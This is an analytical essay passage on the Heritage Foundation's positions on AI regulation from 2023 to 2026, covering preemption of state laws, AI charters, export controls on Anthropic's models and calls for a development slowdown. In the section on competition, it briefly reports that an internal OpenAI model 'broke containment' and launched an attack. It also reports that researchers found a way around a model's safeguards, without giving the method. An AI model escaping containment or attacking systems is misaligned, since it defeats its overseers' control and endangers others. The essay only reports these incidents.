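Denton's other writing suggests that he objected to this kind of regulation, not all regulation. In the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI* (2024), he called it reasonable to demand more transparency about certain private companies' models, but a mistake to put open-source projects under the same scrutiny. He was much more hostile to government AI safety bodies, describing a partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes as a thinly veiled attempt to control what AI systems can say.

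A month later he attacked SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models whose original version used the same threshold of 10^26. In the Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), he proposed rules on how people use a model to address specific risks such as violations of privacy. He mistakenly described the threshold as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, rather than the total operations used in training. He also complained that the bill would burden developers with "meager resources", though by his own account the amended bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

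His larger concern was the power of the biggest technology companies. In *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, published in Compact in March 2024, he argued that the real existential threat from AI was unaccountable companies controlling it in secret, not a superintelligence. Heritage's priorities at the time were similar. Six weeks after Biden signed the order, Heritage held an event called *AI & Human Flourishing* (2023), whose listed subjects were child exploitation, the Chinese Communist Party, surveillance, online censorship and anti-competitive behaviour. The list did not include biological weapons or loss of human control, two of the dangers behind the reporting rules. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which harms mattered, which a better threshold would not have settled.

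A threshold can be based on direct measurement of a model's dangerous abilities, rather than on computing or use. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests of this kind, run by the National Security Agency under a voluntary scheme that Trump created in June 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls such a benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. The benchmark meets Denton's complaint about model size, but the government needs a finished model to test, whereas it can apply a computing threshold before training starts.

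### Frederick on elections

Frederick's most detailed proposals on AI in this period concerned elections. In a written statement for a Senate forum, she warned that AI would make it cheaper to fake voices and videos, write deceptive emails and aim propaganda at narrow groups of voters. She was particularly worried that an adversary could combine fakes with hacking, for example by taking over an official government account just before an election and posting invented images of a terrorist attack.

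She recommended labels and watermarks for AI content in campaigns, tools to detect disinformation, and stronger privacy protections. She also repeated the October article's proposals on explainable and open models. Some of this was close to Biden's policy, since his order also called for labelling AI-generated content. She wrote in a personal capacity and took whole passages from her earlier work at the Center for a New American Security, so the statement is weak evidence of Heritage's position.

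The statement does not mention the Biden order. Blaze Media's *Can we win the tech cold war with China?* accompanies a video interview with her entitled "What Biden Is Doing WRONG with AI", but the article quotes her only on privacy, American values and competition with China. *Some 'Affirmative' Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (Pero, 2024) reports that she told a conservative conference in July 2024 that the movement needed an "affirmative vision for AI". She suggested a digital bill of rights to protect people's freedom to compute as they see fit, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to report large computing clusters. She did not draw that connection herself, and the specific objections to the order are Denton's.

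### Equity and "woke AI"

Many conservatives disliked a different part of the order, which said that AI policy must advance "equity and civil rights". The Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* quoted Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, who said Biden wanted to embed critical race theory in every aspect of AI. It also quoted Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, who imagined race-based tax audits. In Fox News' *Expert warns Biden's AI order has 'wrong priorities' despite some positive reviews*, Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project warned against officials investigating whether an algorithm was "woke" enough. None of them spoke for Heritage, and Denton's comments on the order did not mention equity.

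Two of Heritage's legal staff, Jipping and Malcolm (2025), did make the objection two years later. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, they wrote that the references to equity in Biden's order signalled an intention to use AI "to drive an ideological agenda". They also likened the order to state laws that make models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. The order did force companies to disclose information, but its section on equity sets out principles for federal agencies and refers to unlawful discrimination, without telling developers what a model must say.

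The technology center aimed its complaints about "woke" AI mainly at companies and foreign governments. In his March 2024 article, Denton accused Google's Gemini chatbot of "aggressively woke bias" and blamed the secrecy of closed models. A year later, *"Green Computing" and Woke AI Is a Gift to China* (Cochrane and Dorsey, 2025) connected the complaint to the race with China. Cochrane and Dorsey wrote that Chinese law requires companies to build models that reflect party propaganda. They argued that if Western companies bias their own models for the sake of diversity, they make them less accurate and give up their main advantage, the freedom to build truthful AI. They made a similar argument about climate policy, which they thought would deprive Western AI companies of the energy they need.

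Cochrane and Dorsey's own example weakens their argument. They reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, roughly matched one of OpenAI's most advanced models, even though it censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Political bias therefore does not seem to reduce a country's technical ability much. A biased model may still mislead its users, which is a good reason to object to one, but that reason does not depend on a race with China. The article also shows how far the emphasis had moved since 2023, when Frederick and Denton wanted AI "imbued with American values". Cochrane and Dorsey wanted it free of ideological bias, but did not explain how a developer could distinguish such bias from American values.

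## Heritage on AI regulation under Trump

President Trump revoked the Biden order within days of returning to office. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so most of the remaining rules were state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block those too. Heritage's technology staff opposed the attempt, although members of the Trump administration supported it.

### The moratorium on state laws

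The House version of Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate version would instead have withheld broadband money from states that did not comply. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, Cochrane (2025) objected that the definition of automated decision systems was broad enough to cover TikTok's feed, so the bill could block laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age checks on social media. He also wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices.

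Cochrane thought California and Colorado were imposing European-style rules that hurt small companies and open-source developers, and he suggested that Congress consider narrow limits on such laws. He was willing to preempt the sort of law Denton had attacked in California, but not laws about children, privacy or artists.

Child safety was prominent in the center's case for rules. On a Heritage podcast in May 2025, Hodges, then acting director, attacked Meta over a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors. He called it "ridiculous" to rely on such apps without safeguards. Harrison Dupré, in *The Architects of Project 2025 Are Suddenly Very Concerned About AI Safety*, pointed out that Heritage Action had endorsed the bill containing the moratorium. This is a fair criticism of Heritage as a whole, though a group can endorse a huge budget bill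 without liking every provision. Harrison Dupré's claim that Project 2025 called for widespread deregulation of AI is weaker, since the Mandate's Commerce chapter hardly discusses the subject.

Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsored a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but then opposed it. The Center for American Progress (2025) quotes her warning that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that this provision would have virtually eliminated targeted state regulation and "replaced it with nothing", so the vote does not show that senators opposed all preemption.

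### The proposal for AI charters

On 23 July the White House released its AI Action Plan, which presented AI as a race with China and called for removing regulations that slowed American companies. Heritage welcomed the plan the same day and said it had for years advocated freer access to AI tools combined with protection for Americans' safety and security.

Hodges was more critical two weeks later. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) noted that the plan suggested withholding funds from states that regulated AI too heavily but did not explain how to identify those states. They also thought ten years had been far too long for a moratorium, given how fast AI changes.

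They proposed that Congress let the federal government and the states each offer voluntary "AI charters". A company that met a charter's conditions on matters such as child safety, transparency and ideological bias would get some protection from civil lawsuits. Other states could not impose stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered. If Elon Musk's xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California would have to accept the Texan rules on those subjects. A company without a charter would still have to obey the laws of every state.

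Hodges and Cochrane modeled this on company law, under which Delaware's rules govern the internal affairs of a company incorporated there, wherever it does business. But those rules mainly affect managers and shareholders, who chose their involvement. A Texas charter, by contrast, would determine how well the law protects a child in California. States might also offer lenient charters to attract companies. Hodges and Cochrane relied on minimum federal protections to prevent this, but did not say what those protections should be.

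### Dorsey's argument from trust

Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) responded to their claim that American companies needed freedom from state rules to stay ahead of China.

Dorsey argued that the country that gets people to use AI will win the race, even if another country develops it first. China's government can order people to use AI, but Americans will use it only if they trust it. She cited a finding that 83 percent of people in China consider AI products more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. She thought regulation would create the missing trust. In research by KPMG, an accounting firm, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if there were assurances such as adequate regulation. In a more recent survey,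 81 percent said the same of laws on its responsible use. By this reasoning, preempting state laws without replacing them would reduce trust, slow adoption and help China.

The claim that regulation would increase adoption is the weakest step in the argument. People who say in a survey that laws would make them trust AI may not use it more once the laws exist, and may well use it without them. Dorsey cited Census Bureau data showing that about 10 percent of businesses had adopted AI. A year later the share in the bureau's survey was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although Congress was still drafting national standards that summer. The comparison is rough because such figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. It does not refute Dorsey, since state laws had stayed in force, but it suggests that business use can grow quickly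 without the federal standards she wanted.

Her Chinese figure also fits her argument poorly, because it measures opinion. If 83 percent of people in China already think AI does more good than harm, Beijing hardly needs to force them to use it, and the figure doesn't show that regulation made them think so.

Dorsey's estimates of the effects of AI adoption are also inconsistent. She wrote that generative AI had raised worker productivity by 66 percent and would add 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035. If AI made workers in general 66 percent more productive, output would rise by more than 6 percent even if only a tenth of them used it, so the first figure must apply only to particular tasks. Pethokoukis (2026) reported in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* that a Federal Reserve paper found AI had so far played little or no part in the recent rise in American productivity growth.

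Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and then preempt the state laws that conflicted with them. States were already responding to chatbots that encouraged self-harm or produced sexual content for minors. Removing those laws with nothing in their place would leave families less protected, regardless of the effect on the race with China.

### Trump's order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order without waiting for Congress to act. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. States with "onerous" laws could also lose broadband funding.

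Jipping and Malcolm, the Heritage lawyers who had criticised Biden's references to equity, also doubted parts of Trump's order. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but Congress had passed no law that conflicted with the state AI laws. The administration therefore seemed to be relying on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down some state restrictions on interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court had described the doctrine's core as a ban on favouring in-state businesses, and had refused to extend it to every state law that raises costs in other states. State AI laws generally treat companies from all states alike.

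Jipping and Malcolm also warned that officials could use undefined words such as "onerous" to attack almost any state rule. They saw no reason for a national policy to displace laws that protect children, such as Texas's age checks for pornographic sites, which the Supreme Court had upheld. But they accepted that 50 different sets of rules could burden start-ups, and called a national framework "possible, even laudable". Their objection was to how far the president could go without Congress.

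In March 2026 the White House sent Congress proposals for legislation in seven areas, including child protection, free speech and the preemption of certain state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. By then many people in the debate agreed that there should be no preemption without a national framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). Dorsey agreed too, but that position left open what the framework should contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the White House wanted to ban state laws while discouraging new "open-ended" liability for harm to children.

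In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework and preempt state laws (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much.

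### Swanson and Richards on the AI debate

Swanson took over the technology center that month. His paper with Jay Richards, a Heritage vice president, gave more weight to the dangers of regulation. Swanson and Richards mapped opinion on AI along three lines, none of which matches the usual left-right divide.

| Question | One extreme | The other extreme | Swanson and Richards's position |
|---|---|---|---|
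| How large is the change? | "Deflationists" think recent advances are overhyped | "Inflationists" expect a revolution, perhaps very soon | Take the transformation seriously but avoid hype |
| Is it good? | Transhumanists want to use technology to escape death and the body | Neo-Luddites think new technology is almost entirely harmful | Reject both |
| How should government treat the risks? | Effective altruists want aggressive intervention, even global governance with China | Accelerationists would not slow down for privacy or ethics | Reject global controls, but keep "balanced" American safeguards |

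The map assigns fear of catastrophe to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Yet Swanson and Richards also wrote that people across the political spectrum share concerns about safety. They did not specify which safeguards they would accept, explaining that they wanted to describe the debate before proposing policy.

They were thankful that the federal system divides power, but warned that a patchwork of conflicting and badly considered state laws would destroy America's competitive advantage. They did not call for federal preemption. They rejected a pause in AI development because the United States had to stay ahead of its adversaries. They claimed that safety worries had "nearly ground AI to a halt" under Biden, which is a large exaggeration, since Biden's order did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

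### Competition instead of safety rules

Five weeks later, Swanson (2026) went further in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, writing that "the best regulation is often robust competition" among open and closed models, because customers will choose companies that respect their privacy and security. He suspected that Anthropic and the AI safety community wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies by keeping out new ones. He considered a partnership between government and a few large AI companies the greatest threat.

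Anthropic does want regulation, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported giving government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Large companies can afford the lawyers and tests this requires more easily than start-ups can. But a rule that benefits Anthropic may still be necessary, so the company's motives do not settle whether the danger is real. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In response, Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026) pointed out that plenty of regulated industries thrive.

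Competition works best when the customer is the person at risk, but safety advocates worry most about catastrophic misuse, where the victims are other people. A hospital can choose the AI company that best protects its records, but a criminal attacking the hospital will choose the model with the fewest safeguards. More competition gives the criminal more models to choose from, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards.

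Swanson answered that good AI can counter bad AI. Advanced models had already found and patched thousands of unknown software flaws. When an internal OpenAI model "broke containment", he wrote, the company Hugging Face repelled its attack with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

These are real benefits, but patching can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can distribute a software patch within days or weeks, but they have no comparable remedy for a new biological weapon. The argument about good AI is therefore weakest for the misuse that would do the most damage.

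### How far behind China is

Swanson argued for urgency on the grounds that China was "no longer nine months behind" and had "nearly caught up". He based this on GLM 5.2 and on Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Some evidence supported him. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this successor to Kimi K3 had scored 55 in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and three other leading American models scored 53.

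A small difference in scores can mean a delay of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It put the October lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months, with GLM 5.3 the best open-weight model. Swanson had suggested in July that Chinese models might nearly match the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's leading public model.

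China was therefore close behind in general ability, but "nearly caught up" was too strong, especially for cyber. Epoch AI had already estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap does not seem to have collapsed from nine months.

A short lag also supports more than one policy. It increases the downside of a long American pause, as Swanson argued, and American rules will not bind Moonshot. But it also means that a dangerous ability in an American model may appear in a downloadable model within months, which makes it more valuable to find the ability early and use the time to repair vulnerable systems.

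### The controls on Anthropic's models

Swanson also wrote that in June the White House "bypassed its own executive order" to impose export controls on America's leading AI model. Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under its voluntary testing scheme, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights took this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

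Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

This plainly went against the spirit of the order but did not breach its terms. Section 3(c) limits only what the voluntary scheme authorises, and section 5 preserves the existing powers of government departments. Lutnick relied instead on export control law, and it is doubtful that this law allowed the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. BIS had also advised since 2009 that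 using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

Swanson's explanation that the White House had believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos is also doubtful. According to public reporting cited by Mayer Brown, the letter followed another American company's complaint that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

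Swanson also omitted that the government had lifted the controls by the end of June, a month before his article, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Including this outcome would have helped his argument. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to develop industry standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A private arrangement between officials and a few large companies is much closer to what Swanson feared than the controls, which had shut down the best products of Anthropic, the supposed beneficiary.

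The letter also went much further than Smith and Burack, Heritage's China specialists, had asked, because it restricted citizens of friendly countries too.

### A change of policy or a change of authors

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the administration's shift from the largely hands-off Action Plan to new safeguards in June 2026, prompted partly by the hacking abilities of Mythos. In 2025 Heritage's technology staff had wanted more regulation than the White House did, but by the summer of 2026 the center's director was complaining that the White House had intervened too much.

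Calls to slow AI development grew over the same months. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including Amodei's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the signatories wanted an international framework because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In September, Howell replied for the American Enterprise Institute in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) that AI leaders should find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians.

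Heritage does not appear to have published a comparable reply by early December. Swanson's article came out two days after the statement but did not mention it. The nearest thing to a Heritage position is his June paper with Richards, in which they rejected a pause, arguing that the United States would fall behind China. That objection has less force against a slowdown that China also accepts, but they also opposed global controls.

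Other staff at the center still wanted rules. In *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, published three days before Swanson's article, his colleague Tutor (2026) criticised Meta for letting users make AI images from other people's public Instagram posts unless those people opted out. She warned that without "meaningful guardrails", including privacy law, AI companies would go as far as they could. Swanson agreed that the government should address AI's effects on children and families.

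Heritage's writers did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation. Dorsey's support, for example, depended on the subject. In *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) opposed blanket bans on new data centres, partly because China was investing in its own. Seven months earlier, Dorsey had rejected a similar argument from competition when others used it against state AI laws. The two positions are compatible, because a state can allow data centres while regulating chatbots.

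These differences more likely reflect the views of individual authors than a change in Heritage's policy. Heritage has not withdrawn its staff's earlier work or endorsed preemption without federal standards, and Cochrane already opposed "doomer" laws in 2025. The clearest difference is that Hodges, Cochrane and Dorsey treated state laws mainly as protection against large technology companies, while Swanson sees regulation mainly as a way for those companies to gain power. But Heritage chose Swanson to run the center, and his view will probably influence its future work more than a visiting research associate's.
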